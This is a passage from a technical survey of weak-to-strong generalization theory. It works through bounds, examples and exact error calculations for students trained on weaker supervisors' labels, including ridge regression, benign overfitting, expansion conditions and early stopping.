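The bound limits both how much worse and how much better the student can be than a supervisor it closely imitates. The paper points out a tension here, since training minimizes the same quantity that limits the improvement. Yao and colleagues show in their paper on reverse KL that the misfit on the right-hand side can be measured in either direction, and they reduce the constant in the limit on improvement from (√2/γ)·log(1/γ) to √2/γ.

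Even the smaller constant is too large for the bound to constrain real models. Yao and colleagues used γ = 0.001 in their experiments, which makes the constant about 1,400. At that γ, no model's KL error can exceed log 1000, or about 6.9, so the bound is informative only if the misfit is below about 0.00002.

The earlier of the two papers, by Yao and colleagues, also gives a bound on calibration, the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Under this bound, the calibration errors of student and supervisor differ by at most 2√(1 − exp(−KL(W‖S))). With the paper's definition of calibration error, this can't be true in general. Take two equally likely inputs, the first always in class 1 and the second never. A supervisor that outputs 0.5 on both is perfectly calibrated, because half of the inputs given 0.5 are in class 1. If a student outputs 0.51 on the first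 and 0.49 on the second, the bound allows its calibration error to differ from the supervisor's by only about 0.03. But the student gives 0.51 only to inputs in class 1 and 0.49 only to inputs outside it, so its calibration error is 0.98 on a scale from 0 to 2. The paper's advice to avoid pairing a badly calibrated supervisor with a student that overfits to it may still be sound, but it needs other support.

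### Averaging over supervisors

Xu and colleagues drop convexity and realizability in a different way, by treating both models as random. The supervisor depends on which examples it was trained on and on other randomness in training, and the student depends on the supervisor and on randomness of its own. All errors and misfits are then averages over both models as well as over inputs.

If the whole procedure were repeated many times, several runs might end with the same student, possibly after training with different supervisors. Xu and colleagues use the term "posterior mean teacher" for the average of the supervisors' predictions over those runs, E[W | S], written here as W̄.

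Under squared error, the argument starts from the identity in the previous section, Gain = Misfit + 2E[(T − S)(S − W)]. Among runs with the same student, T − S does not change, so W can be replaced by its average W̄. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average product of two quantities by their average squares, then gives

E[(T − S)²] ≤ E[(T − W)²] − E[(S − W)²] + ε, where ε = 2√(E[(T − S)²]·E[(S − W̄)²])

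For other Bregman divergences, Xu and colleagues use a generalized bias-variance decomposition. For any fixed prediction y, the supervisors' average divergence from it splits into two parts:

E[D(y, W)] = D(y, W̃) + E[D(W̃, W)]

W̃ is the "dual mean": apply ψ′ to each supervisor's output, average the results, and convert back. For KL this means averaging log-odds, so 0.75 is the dual mean of 0.9 and 0.5. The last term is a variance and does not depend on y. Writing the decomposition once for the target and once for the student, then subtracting, cancels the variance. The result is their Theorem 4.1:

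E[D(T, S)] ≤ E[D(T, W)] − E[D(S, W)] + ε₁

ε₁ = √E[(T − S)²] · √E[(ψ′(S) − E[ψ′(W) | S])²]

If the student equals the dual mean of the supervisors that could have produced it, the residual ε₁ is zero and the gain equals the misfit. A companion inequality swaps the arguments of every divergence. Its misfit is the forward KL that ordinary training minimizes, and its residual is zero when the student equals the ordinary posterior mean. But like the identity for logistic heads, it measures error with the target in the second argument.

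The theorem needs no assumptions about the student's class because the residual covers any amount by which the inequality would otherwise fail. With a single fixed supervisor, for example, there is nothing to average over, so W̄ is W itself, and ε is twice the square root of the student's error times the misfit. The squared-error inequality is then just the triangle inequality, which holds for any three functions. For the earlier student that could output only 0 or 10u, with an error of 100 and a misfit of 16, the residual is 80, and the theorem gives 100 ≤ 36 − 16 + 80, which is true but unhelpful. Without convexity and realizability to fix the sign of the cross term, one must show separately for each kind of student that the residual is small.

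A zero residual also means that the whole gain comes from lower variance. If S = W̄, the student's predictions have the same average over runs as the supervisor's, so the two models have the same bias, and the students improve only by scattering less around that average. The same holds for KL with dual means. The students therefore keep in full any mistake that supervisors make in every run. In their own experiments, Xu and colleagues found that bias made up most of the students' loss and that larger students mainly reduced the bias, which the zero-residual case cannot explain.

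The posterior mean is usually impossible to compute, because nobody can retrain the supervisor enough times to find all the runs that lead to one student. Xu and colleagues suggest averaging several supervisors instead. This should reduce variance, as ensembles usually do, but the average of all supervisors is not the same as the average of those that lead to a particular student. If the student retains enough information to identify its supervisor, the posterior mean is that one supervisor, and a student that matches it has no gain.

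### An example where the residual vanishes

Xu and colleagues use a case of ridge regression to show that a student can reach its posterior mean without copying its supervisor. Inputs x have d independent Gaussian coordinates, each with variance 1/d. The supervisor predicts w·x, where each coordinate of w is Gaussian with variance B and its mean is the corresponding coordinate of a fixed vector m. The squared length of m stays below a constant c as d grows. The student passes x through a fixed random layer of hidden units and fits the output weights to n of the supervisor's labels, with a fixed ridge penalty.

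The dimensions then grow together. The ratio n/d approaches a number γ₂ between 0 and 1, so there are fewer labels than input coordinates, and the number of hidden units grows faster than d. In this limit,

Misfit → B(1 − γ₂) and ε → 0

The n labelled inputs span a fraction γ₂ of all directions. In those directions the student learns w almost perfectly, and in the rest it predicts zero. The misfit comes from the part of w in the remaining directions. Given the student, the best guess for that part of w is the part of m in the same directions, which is almost zero because m is so short. So the student is close to its posterior mean but still differs from its supervisor.

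However, the same condition on m leaves almost nothing to learn. Suppose the true target is the supervisors' mean function, m·x. Its variance is at most c/d, which goes to zero, so the error of a model that always outputs zero also goes to zero. The supervisor's error is B and the student's is Bγ₂. The student does better than the supervisor because it leaves out part of the supervisor's noise, and it would do better still if it left out all of it.

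To include a real signal, let the squared length of m grow in proportion to d, so that the target m·x has a fixed variance s. The student's error is then

γ₂B + (1 − γ₂)s

The first term is the noise that the student copies in the directions it has seen, and the second is the signal that it misses in the others. The gain is (1 − γ₂)(B − s), which is positive only if B is larger than s. A model that always predicts zero has an error of s, so this student outperforms its supervisor only when the supervisor is worse than that model. For example, with B = 1, s = 4 and γ₂ = 0.5, the supervisor's error is 1 and the student's is 2.5. The residual is also no longer zero, because the misfit is (1 − γ₂)(B + s), which exceeds the gain by 2(1 − γ₂)s.

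The example shows that a shortage of labels can filter noise and that the posterior-mean condition can be met. It doesn't show a student recovering a signal that its supervisor had only partly learned. A target unrelated to m would not change this, because the supervisors' average prediction would then carry almost no information about the target.

Xu and colleagues also use the example to explain why a larger student makes the effect easier to observe. In the proof, adding hidden units has the same effect as reducing the ridge penalty. With γ₁ hidden units per input coordinate, the effective penalty is the original divided by γ₁. A student with the supervisor's d features and a vanishing penalty would reach the same limit, much like the equal-sized student that Zeinalpour and Najafi study. Xu and colleagues add that growing the student does not necessarily maximize the gain, and describe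 B(1 − γ₂) as the minimum that the gain approaches as the student grows. Their result concerns when a gain is guaranteed and provides little information about what a large pretrained model contributes through better features.

### Entropy and reverse cross-entropy

KL and cross-entropy differ by an entropy term in the reverse direction too. Reverse cross-entropy, RCE(W, S), is the average of −S log W − (1 − S) log(1 − W), and it equals KL(S‖W) + H(S). Substituting this into their theorem, Xu and colleagues get

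E[CE(T, S)] ≤ E[CE(T, W)] − E[RCE(W, S)] + E[H(S)] + ε₁

They infer that a student with low entropy, meaning confident predictions, is more likely to outperform its supervisor. This would fit the success of Burns and colleagues' confidence term. But the inequality is the same as before, with KL(S‖W) written as a difference, and changing the student's confidence changes RCE and the residual as well as the entropy. Suppose the supervisor gives class 1 a probability of 0.75 and the student raises this to 0.95. If class 1 is correct, the loss falls from 0.29 to 0.05. If it is wrong, the loss rises from 1.39 to 3.00. The student's entropy is the same in both cases, so the benefit of confidence depends on whether the class the supervisor favors is correct.

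The case for reverse cross-entropy as a training loss is more concrete. Ordinary cross-entropy stops changing the student's probability once it matches the supervisor's probability, W. The slope of reverse cross-entropy is log((1 − W)/W), which depends only on the supervisor. If the supervisor outputs 0.51, ordinary cross-entropy moves the student to 0.51, while reverse cross-entropy pushes it weakly all the way to 1. The student therefore learns which class the supervisor assigns the higher probability, but not how high that probability is.

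Xu and colleagues formalize this by shrinking every binary label towards 1/2 by the same factor. They prove that the student that minimizes reverse cross-entropy on the shrunken labels also minimizes it on the originals. The proof assumes that the original labels are almost certain. If their confidence varies, the claim can fail for a student that can't choose each answer separately. For example, suppose three equally likely inputs have labels 0.999, 0.2 and 0.2, and the student must give the same answer to all three. On the original labels, the first label outweighs the other two, and the student chooses class 1. If all three labels move 90% of the way to 1/2, the other two outweigh the first, and the student chooses class 2.

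Reverse cross-entropy also lacks the guarantee that reverse KL has. In the earlier two-input example, with supervisor outputs of 0.9 and 0.5, it drives the student to 1 instead of the dual mean of 0.75. The true probability is 0.9, so a student at 1 has infinite cross-entropy. If the student's output were capped at 0.999, its KL error would be 0.37, twice the supervisor's. This error matters less if the true labels are certain, or if only accuracy counts, since 0.75 and 0.999 lead to the same decision.

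Reverse cross-entropy also does not work as a measure of error in this theory. Xu and colleagues note that in the ideal case where the student equals the ordinary posterior mean, the gain in reverse cross-entropy is smaller than the gain in KL. In fact the gain is exactly zero, because RCE(T, S) is linear in the student's output and does not change when the supervisors are replaced by their average.

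Some experimental evidence favours the reverse losses. Yao and colleagues trained GPT-2 models on two datasets of preferred and rejected chatbot replies, with 4,000 weak labels in each. Reverse KL gave higher accuracy than forward KL in all 12 combinations of dataset, supervisor and student, and reverse cross-entropy matched or beat ordinary cross-entropy in 10. With reverse losses, the student at least matched its supervisor in 10 of the 12. The theorem concerns loss rather than accuracy and assumes a convex class and a realizable target, so the other two combinations do not contradict it. Nor are the 12 wins over forward KL evidence for the theorem, since it does not compare the two losses.

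## Which supervisor errors pass through the student's representation

Xue and colleagues use the two models' representations to predict which of the supervisor's errors a student will copy. The misfit inequality can't be used to predict this. In their setting, both models are linear heads trained by ridge regression on frozen representations, and the strong ceiling is trained on the same n inputs as the student.

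The theorem concerns the student's shortfall, the mean squared difference between the student's and the ceiling's predictions on new inputs. If the ceiling is almost perfect, the shortfall nearly equals the student's error. If the student's penalty is small and its important features have similar variances, the student's error is approximately the shortfall plus the ceiling's error.

### Principal and non-principal features

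Xue and colleagues split each representation into two parts. The principal part consists of the directions in feature space along which the features' variances and their correlations with the labels are nearly the same in a sample as in the population, so what a linear head learns from these directions carries over to new inputs. The non-principal part consists of all other directions.

The theorem assumes decomposability, which means that the non-principal part behaves like faint, high-dimensional noise. The non-principal features must have little variance in any single direction and almost the same squared length for every training input. The features of any two inputs must also be nearly perpendicular. If the ridge penalty is large enough, small non-principal features need not follow this pattern.

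One representation that qualifies has k features with variance 1 and many weak random features. The number of labels must be much larger than k², and the number of features must be much larger than the square of the number of labels. With 10,000 labels, that means far more than 100 million features. The last layer of a language model typically has only a few thousand, but the gradient-based representation that approximates full fine-tuning has one feature per model weight.

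A representation with low intrinsic dimension, meaning that only a few of its directions effectively matter, also qualifies, whatever its nominal size, and all of it can count as principal. But with n labels and a largest feature variance of order 1, the proof then requires a penalty of at least n^(−0.1), or about 0.4 for 10,000 labels. It may be possible to improve the exponent, but the current proof does not cover training with little or no penalty in this case.

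### The theorem

Let y be the vector of true labels for the n inputs that the supervisor labels. A model's kernel matrix K has one row and one column per input, and each entry is the inner product of two inputs' representations, so it records which inputs look similar to the model. Using only the principal features, define for each model

P = (K/n) · (K/n + (β + γ)I)^(−1)

Here I is the identity matrix, β is the ridge penalty, and γ is the squared length of an input's non-principal features divided by the number of training inputs. P keeps the part of a label vector that the model can express through its principal features. It multiplies the component along each eigenvector of K/n by s/(s + β + γ), where s is the eigenvalue. This is the shrinkage factor of ridge regression with penalty β + γ, so the non-principal features act like an additional penalty of γ. When β + γ is small compared with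 the nonzero eigenvalues, P is almost an ordinary projection.

With P_w for the supervisor and P_s for the student, Theorem 3.8 states that, with high probability,

Shortfall = ‖P_s(I − P_w)y/√n‖² ± o(1)

The bars denote the length of a vector, and o(1) is a term that vanishes as n grows.

In the proof, the supervisor trained on different inputs from the n it labels for the student. Its non-principal features are nearly perpendicular from one input to the next, so only its principal features contribute to its predictions on the n inputs. Those predictions are close to P_w·y, which makes its errors close to (I − P_w)y. Ridge regression is linear in the labels, so the difference between the ceiling model and the student is what the student's head would learn with those errors as labels. Only the part learned through the student's principal features, P_s(I − P_w)y, affects predictions on new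 inputs.

The shortfall comes from what the student can learn but the supervisor cannot. Suppose part of the target depends on a feature that the student has and the supervisor lacks. The supervisor leaves that part out of its labels, so the student trained on them leaves it out too, while the ceiling would have learned it. If the student also lacked the feature, there would be no shortfall, because the ceiling would miss that part as well. A student with no useful features has P_s = 0 and no shortfall, so a small shortfall is not enough to make a good student.

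The theorem also leads to an expression for the gain. Xue and colleagues show that the supervisor's error is close to ‖(I − P_w)y/√n‖² and the ceiling's to ‖(I − P_s)y/√n‖². If P_s is almost an ordinary projection, Pythagoras's theorem then gives

Gain ≈ ‖(I − P_s)(I − P_w)y/√n‖² − ‖(I − P_s)y/√n‖²

This is the size of the supervisor's error outside the student's principal features, minus the size of the target outside them. Li and Cai's formula has the same form, but "outside" there means beyond everything the student can represent. Here the student may still gain even if it fits the error on its training inputs, provided it does so through non-principal features.

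In this theorem, the supervisor's errors come only from its representation and its penalty. Errors from a small or noisy training set vanish in the limit, so the theorem does not cover them.

### A measure that needs no labels

The formula for the shortfall contains the true labels y, but a bound can do without them. For a matrix M, let ‖M‖ be the largest factor by which M can stretch any vector. Then ‖My‖ is at most ‖M‖·‖y‖, so

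Shortfall ≤ C·‖P_s(I − P_w)‖² + o(1)

where C is the average squared label. C is the same for every supervisor on a given task, so ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖ can rank supervisors for a given student using only unlabelled inputs. In Xue and colleagues' experiments, this measure correlated strongly with the student's error, even when they fine-tuned whole models.

The measure lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the worst possible labelling. If the student has one strong feature that is unrelated to anything in the supervisor's representation, the measure is close to 1, even when the task doesn't involve that feature. A large value therefore doesn't imply a large shortfall, although a small value does guarantee a small one for any labels of a given average size. The measure also isn't suitable for choosing between students, because a student with no useful features would get the best possible value,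 0.

For real models, nobody knows exactly which features are principal. Xue and colleagues keep the directions whose variance exceeds some fraction of the largest variance, and replace β + γ with a single number that also accounts for effects such as early stopping. The measure therefore has four settings, two for the student and two shared by all supervisors. Tuning these settings to match the students' actual errors would require true labels.

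### Memorizing labels without repeating the errors

The theorem accounts for the numbers in Xue and colleagues' example of benign overfitting from the first section. The supervisor's main feature is √η·y + √(1 − η)·ζ. Here y is the true label, ζ is noise independent of y, both have variance 1, and η sets the signal strength. The student's main feature is y itself, and each model also has very many tiny random features.

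The supervisor's best weight on its main feature is √η. With η = 0.6, it therefore predicts

ηy + √(η(1 − η))·ζ ≈ 0.6y + 0.49ζ

The supervisor's error is 0.4y − 0.49ζ, which has a mean square of 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student's only principal feature is y, so P_s keeps the 0.4y and removes the noise. On new inputs, the student predicts 0.6y, and its mean squared error is 0.16. Its predictions differ from the supervisor's by 0.49ζ, so the misfit is η(1 − η) = 0.24. The gain is (1 − η) − (1 − η)², which is also η(1 − η).

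| | Student's training inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's error | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Student's error | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| Misfit | 0 | 0.24 |
| Gain | 0 | 0.24 |

The student matches its supervisor on the training inputs by storing the noise in its random features. With n labels and d such features, the stored noise adds only about 0.24n/d to the student's mean squared error on a new input. For 100 labels and a million features, that is 0.000024.

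Memorization is harmless, but it does not cause the gain. Without random features, the student would still predict about 0.6y, but its misfit would be 0.24 on the training inputs as well.

The example is consistent with the misfit inequality, which concerns the supervisor's projection over the whole input distribution. That projection is 0.6y because the student's random features are unrelated to the supervisor's output, and the trained student is close to 0.6y on new inputs. Charikar and colleagues' finite-sample theorem could not have established this, because its proof requires every function in the student's class to have about the same misfit on the sample as on new inputs. Here the trained student's misfit is 0 on the sample and 0.24 on new inputs.

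The label-free bound is too loose to predict the gain in this example, since it gives 0.4, the supervisor's own error. Xue and colleagues have another bound, based on ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, that covers mainly labels the student can express and adds a term for the ceiling's error. This bound gives exactly 0.16.

More generally, Xue and colleagues prove that overfitting is benign under three conditions: the student's non-principal features are uniform enough, and its penalty small enough, for it to fit any labels; the ceiling is nearly perfect; and the shortfall is smaller than the supervisor's error. The random features must also not be too large. If their squared length equalled the number of labels, γ would be 1 and P_s would keep only half of the component along y. *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression* (2025) examines a similar dependence in ordinary regression when the features have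 one dominant direction, called the spike. Overfitting can then be benign, moderately harmful or catastrophic, depending on how strong the spike is and how well the target aligns with it.

### A supervisor that is close to guessing

*Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting* (Wu and Sahai, 2024) gives an earlier and more extreme case. The supervisor's accuracy on a two-class task approaches 50%. The student can represent the supervisor exactly and fits all of its labels, yet the student's accuracy approaches 100%.

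The features are Gaussian. If the supervisor has n true labels, the student has n^p features. Of these, n^r are "favoured" and have variance n^(p−q−r), and the rest have variance of about 1. The true class is the sign of one favoured feature. The supervisor, whose exponents are p_w, q_w and r_w, has some of the student's features of each kind, but its favoured features stand out less. Both models use the smallest weights that fit their labels exactly.

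Let the number of weak labels be n^u. The student's error goes to 0 if

u > q_w + r_w − min(1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r))

and to 1/2, the error of random guessing, if u is below this threshold. The supervisor itself is close to guessing when p_w + 1 < 2(q_w + r_w). The theorem also has upper limits on the number of weak labels: u must be less than q + r and less than (p + 1 + q + r − q_w − r_w)/2.

For example, if the student's exponents are p = 2, q = 0.75 and r = 0.5, and the supervisor's are 1.8, 1.1 and 0.5, the student needs more than n^1.1 weak labels, and the theorem applies up to n^1.25. For n = 10,000, that is about 25,000 to 100,000 labels. These figures indicate only the scale, because the theorem describes a limit and ignores constant factors.

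The student succeeds because each weak label contains a little information about the true feature. In this regime, the trained weights are roughly the sum of the inputs, each multiplied by its weak label. The true feature's contribution grows in proportion to the number of labels, while chance correlations with other features grow only as its square root. The higher variance of the favoured features also amplifies the true feature relative to the many ordinary ones. Wu and Sahai call the true feature's contribution to the student's output "survival" and the size of everything else "contamination". The student's accuracy is

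1/2 + (1/π)·arctan(survival/contamination)

so a ratio of 1 gives 75% and a ratio of 10 gives about 97%.

Xue and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case. The ordinary features have so much total variance that γ grows without limit and P_s goes to zero. The student's outputs on new inputs shrink towards zero, and only their signs are informative. With labels of +1 and −1, the supervisor's squared error is about 2, the student's is about 1, and the misfit is about 1. Gain and misfit are equal, but they would also be equal for a student that always output zero, so under squared error we can't tell from the misfit whether this student has learned anything.

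Accuracy changes sharply from guessing to near-perfect only when a single favoured feature determines the true class. Wu and Sahai argue that if the class depends on a combination of several features, accuracy moves between intermediate levels instead. In their simulations, with 50 true labels and up to about 160 weak ones, accuracy rose gradually. Overfitting was again tolerable but not useful, since a simpler student that averaged the examples of each class, which resembles stopping training early, did significantly better than the one that fitted every label.

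Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate its supervisor once weak labels far outnumber features. They also expect imitation with fewer labels if the features behind the supervisor's mistakes are moderately prominent in the student's representation. They do not prove either claim.

### Students that cannot fit the errors

A student may also avoid a supervisor's error because fitting it would force the student to make other errors. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) develops this idea for classification without assuming linear heads or Gaussian features. Each input has a set of neighbours, such as the paraphrases of a film review. A student is robust at an input if it gives the input and all of the input's neighbours the same label.

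Within one true class, the supervisor labels a fraction α of the inputs wrongly. The expansion condition, with constant c, concerns the correctly labelled inputs on which a student is right and robust. If these make up a large enough share of all correctly labelled inputs in the class, their neighbours must include at least c times that share of the wrongly labelled ones.

For example, suppose c = 0.8 and the student is right and robust on 90% of the correctly labelled inputs. Then at least 72% of the wrongly labelled inputs have a neighbour in that 90%, and because the student is robust on those neighbours, it labels these inputs correctly too. If the supervisor labels 20% of all inputs wrongly (α = 0.2), the student's error is at most 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.28 = 0.136.

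Lang and colleagues' theorem expresses this in terms of how often the student disagrees with its supervisor. For a student that is robust everywhere and does not disagree too often,

student's error ≤ disagreement + α(1 − 3c/2)

The student therefore beats its supervisor if they disagree on less than 3cα/2 of the inputs. Each non-robust input adds to the bound. A version of the theorem assumes a stricter form of expansion and allows students that give most inputs the same label as most of those inputs' neighbours.

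Disagreement raises this bound on the student's error, whereas misfit lowers the bound in Charikar and colleagues' inequality. The two results are compatible. A perfect student would disagree with its supervisor on the fraction α of inputs that the supervisor gets wrong, and expansion already ensures that a robust student corrects many of those errors. Any further disagreement may consist of new errors. The misfit inequality applies to a student that is already as close to its supervisor as its class allows.

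Lang and colleagues tested the condition on film reviews. Their supervisor was a rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if it occurs less often. A student that only counts words can copy this rule exactly, but a linear classifier on embeddings from SentenceBERT, a pretrained sentence model, could not.

| True class | Estimated c | Rule's error | Bound | Student's error (worst of five runs) |
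|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| Positive | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.35 |

The bound correctly separated the class where the student improved on the rule from the one where it did not, but two classes are little evidence. The values of c are also uncertain. Finding the set of inputs with the worst expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues estimated c from the sets that arose in repeated training runs.

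Xue and colleagues object that this account attributes the correction of errors entirely to underfitting and so leaves out benign overfitting. This fairly describes the intuition behind the account, but the theorem is broader because it measures disagreement over the whole input distribution. A student that memorized its training labels could still satisfy the theorem if it were robust on most other inputs, though the theorem does not explain why training would produce such a student.

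## Exact error calculations for linear and random-feature students

A supervisor can make errors because its training labels are few or noisy, or because it has too few features to fit the target. When the supervisor and student are both linear in their trained weights, researchers can calculate exactly how much of this error the student removes.

In the basic setting, the supervisor is a linear regression fit to n true labels, each equal to the target plus random noise with variance σ². The supervisor labels m new inputs, and the student is a linear regression fit to those weak labels. Both models' test errors depend on the random training data, but as the numbers of features and labels grow together, the errors converge to fixed values. Explicit formulas called deterministic equivalents give these values, and they usually match simulations with a few hundred features.

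Several of the calculations assume that the features' variance in the i-th principal direction follows a power law, i^(−α). With α = 2, the tenth direction has 1% of the variance of the first.

Most of the gains come from shrinkage. Suppose that in one direction the target has variance s, and the supervisor's error has mean square v and is unrelated to the target. If the student multiplies the supervisor's weight in this direction by a number g between 0 and 1, the student's error is

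(1 − g)²s + g²v

The term with s is the signal the student loses, and the term with v is the noise it copies from the supervisor. The student improves on the supervisor when g is between (s − v)/(s + v) and 1. A little shrinkage always helps. For example, reducing g from 1 to 0.99 removes about 2% of the noise but only 0.01% of the signal.

### Correcting a supervisor with too little regularization

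Moniri and Hassani study ridge regression on features with equal variance in every direction. For example, suppose the target and the label noise both have variance 1, and the supervisor trains on three true labels per feature with no ridge penalty. Its error is then 0.5. A student trained on unlimited weak labels with a ridge penalty of λ learns the supervisor's weights multiplied by g = 1/(1 + λ).

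| Student's penalty | g | Lost signal | Copied noise | Student error | Gain | Misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.02 | 0.66 | −0.16 | 0.96 |

A penalty of 0.5 works best. It removes 0.28 of noise but also 0.11 of signal. Any penalty between 0 and 2 gives some gain.

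As the penalty increases, the misfit keeps growing, but the gain peaks and then turns negative. Charikar and colleagues' inequality doesn't apply, because this student could represent its supervisor exactly and only the penalty prevents it. The misfit therefore contains discarded signal as well as noise, so the student can do worse than its supervisor even when the misfit is large.

The supervisor could have reduced its error to 0.30 on its own by using its optimal penalty, which is σ² times the number of features per true label, or 1/3 in this example. Moniri and Hassani assume that the target's weights follow a Gaussian distribution, which makes the supervisor with this penalty the best possible estimate from its training data. A student trained only on that supervisor's predictions therefore can't have a lower average error.

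Li and Cai describe how a penalty on the supervisor can add to the student's error. The supervisor's penalty shrinks the signal and the student's penalty shrinks it further, so the two biases reinforce each other. This extra error disappears if the supervisor has no penalty.

With fewer weak labels than features, the student also loses information about the supervisor's function, and a gain becomes harder to achieve. Suppose again that the supervisor has no penalty and that its error is v, on a scale where always predicting zero gives an error of 1. Moniri and Hassani's exact error formula implies that some student penalty produces a gain only if

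v > (1 + q)/(3 − q), where q = √(1 − m/d)

and d is the number of features. The threshold is 1/3 when there are almost as many labels as features, and it approaches 1 when labels are very scarce. The supervisor in the example, with v = 0.5, needs a student with at least eight weak labels for every nine features. Moniri and Hassani's Theorem 5 prints this condition with different signs. The printed version would allow a gain over a nearly optimal supervisor, which their exact formula rules out.

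Moniri and Hassani also consider a weighted ridge penalty, which shrinks some directions more than others. A student whose weighting suits the target can outperform even a supervisor with an optimal ordinary penalty. For instance, if the target involves only half of the directions and the student's penalty suppresses the other half, the student removes the noise in that other half without losing signal. Such a student resembles the projection student, which drops certain directions completely. Moniri and Hassani suggest that a strong model might get a suitable weighting from its architecture or from better pretraining.

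### Weak labels that are better than true labels

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2024), in *High-dimensional Analysis of Knowledge Distillation*, compare the student with a different benchmark, the strong ceiling, which is the same model trained on the same number of true labels. They prove that in ridgeless regression the student trained on weak labels can have a lower error than this ceiling. They also derive the best labelling model for the student and find that it may omit some of the weaker features, depending on the data.

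A simpler case shows how leaving features out can help. Suppose a student fits its weights by ordinary least squares, with twice as many labels as features. Part of the target, with variance 0.1, depends on features that the student lacks. If the student trains on true labels, its total error is 0.2. Half of this comes from missing that part of the target, and half from that part acting like random noise in the labels. A supervisor that omits this part but is otherwise perfect has an error of 0.1, and so does a student trained on its labels.

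In this case the student beats the ceiling but doesn't improve on its supervisor. Neither kind of success implies the other, so results on one benchmark don't transfer to the other. The example also shows that a "ceiling" trained on limited labels isn't an upper limit, and that PGR is hard to interpret when the ceiling is low.

Ildiz and colleagues also find that weak labels can't improve the scaling law. With either weak or true labels, the student's error falls as the same power of the number of labels.

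### Early stopping and the quadratic limit

Medvedev and colleagues assume unlimited data and no label noise. Their supervisor is a random-feature network with the best possible output weights, so it errs only because it has too few features. The student is a much wider network of the same kind, and they stop its training early.

Scale the target f* so that its mean square is 1, and let L be the supervisor's error. Because the supervisor's function f_w is the projection of f* onto what its features can represent,

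f_w = (1 − L)f* + r

where r is perpendicular to f* and has a mean square of L(1 − L). The supervisor understates the target by a fraction L, which contributes L² to its error. The rest of the error comes from r. If L is 0.1, the understatement contributes 0.01 and r contributes 0.09.

Early stopping can remove most of r if the student learns it slowly. Suppose the student learns at speed 1 along the target and at speed 0.01 in the directions that make up r. After a training time of 5, it has learned 99% of the supervisor's component along the target and only 5% of r, and its error is 0.011. After a time of 500, it has also learned nearly all of r, and its error has risen to 0.099.

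Removing r completely would leave an error of L². Medvedev and colleagues prove that the student's error can fall to roughly L² for linear networks and to at most about L^1.49 for ReLU networks, whose hidden units output zero for negative inputs. The exponents they fitted to numerical results were 1.85 and 2.03, both close to 2.

They also prove that the student's error can't be lower than ¾L², whenever training stops. The reason is that a student starting from zero can only shrink the supervisor's components, so it can't undo the understatement. One way to get the constant is geometric. All functions that such shrinkage can produce lie in a ball whose diameter runs from the zero function to f_w. The ball's radius is √(1 − L)/2, and its centre is at a distance of √(1 + 3L)/2 from the target. The student's error is therefore at least

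(√(1 + 3L) − √(1 − L))²/4

which is never less than ¾L². A chain of very wide students, each trained on the previous one's outputs, doesn't escape this limit if they all have the same kind of features. Shrinking several times still multiplies each component by a number between 0 and 1.

The limit depends on how the supervisor is wrong. If the supervisor's function were f* + r, with no understatement of f*, a student that filtered out r would have no error. A supervisor with noisy training labels can be much closer to this case than one whose only problem is having too few features. The limit also doesn't apply to a pretrained student that starts from something better than zero.

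### How long the student can train

Oliveira and Paquette calculate which stopping times achieve the quadratic improvement. Their inputs are points on a sphere in d dimensions, and the target is a spherical harmonic, the sphere's equivalent of a sine wave. Higher-degree harmonics vary more rapidly and take the student longer to learn. If the target has degree k, a supervisor with d^a ReLU features has error of order d^−(a − k) when a is above k. Otherwise, its error doesn't shrink with d.

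The table gives the results for a degree-2 target and a supervisor with d⁷ features. A ReLU network of this kind can learn only degree 1 and the even degrees.

| Highest degree learned before stopping | Supervisor error L | Student error | Student error as a power of L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | d^−5 | constant | none |
| 2 or 4 | d^−5 | d^−10 | 2 |
| 6 | d^−5 | d^−7 | 1.4 |
| 8 or more | d^−5 | d^−5 | 1 |

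If training stops too early, the student hasn't learned the target. If it continues to degree 8, the student has also learned the directions near the limit of the supervisor's capacity, where most of the supervisor's error is. In general, the improvement is quadratic if the student stops at or after degree k and before degree (a + k)/2, and it disappears at degree a. Reaching degree g takes about d^(g+1) time, so in high dimensions there is a long interval between learning the target and copying the errors.

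Targets with several components are harder, because one stopping time has to suit all of them. Oliveira and Paquette give an example with a large component of degree 2 and a small one of degree 4. With d⁵ features, the supervisor can learn both, and either component alone would allow a quadratic improvement. But by the time the student has learned the small component, it has also started to copy the supervisor's degree-4 errors, which come from the large component. When the small component's variance is proportional to d⁻⁵, the best student error is of order L^(5/3).

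With only d³ features, the supervisor can't learn the degree-4 component. If that component's variance is proportional to 1/d, both models' errors are of order 1/d at every useful stopping time, and the student improves on its supervisor by at most a constant factor. Early stopping can remove errors the supervisor added, but the student can't recover the degree-4 component because it is missing from the labels.

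Now let k be the highest degree in the target. If the supervisor can learn every component of the target, stopping between degrees k and a still divides the error by at least a factor of order d^(a − k). These theorems assume that the random features behave like Gaussian ones in high dimensions. Simulations in up to 28 dimensions agreed closely with the formulas.

### Scaling exponents with a tuned ridge penalty

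In *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) give both models limited labels, limited width and a ridge penalty. They ask whether the student's error falls as a higher power of n, the number of true labels, than the supervisor's.

The error depends on how many directions each model effectively fits, written n^z. The number of labels, the number of features or the penalty determines z, whichever is most restrictive. For very wide networks, noise contributes a term of order n^(z − 1) to the supervisor's error, and missed signal contributes one of order n^(−2αrz). Here r, capped at 1, describes how quickly the target's components shrink from one direction to the next. Fitting more directions captures more signal but also more noise, and the best compromise is z = 1/(1 + 2αr), which gives an error of order n^(−2αr/(1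 + 2αr)).

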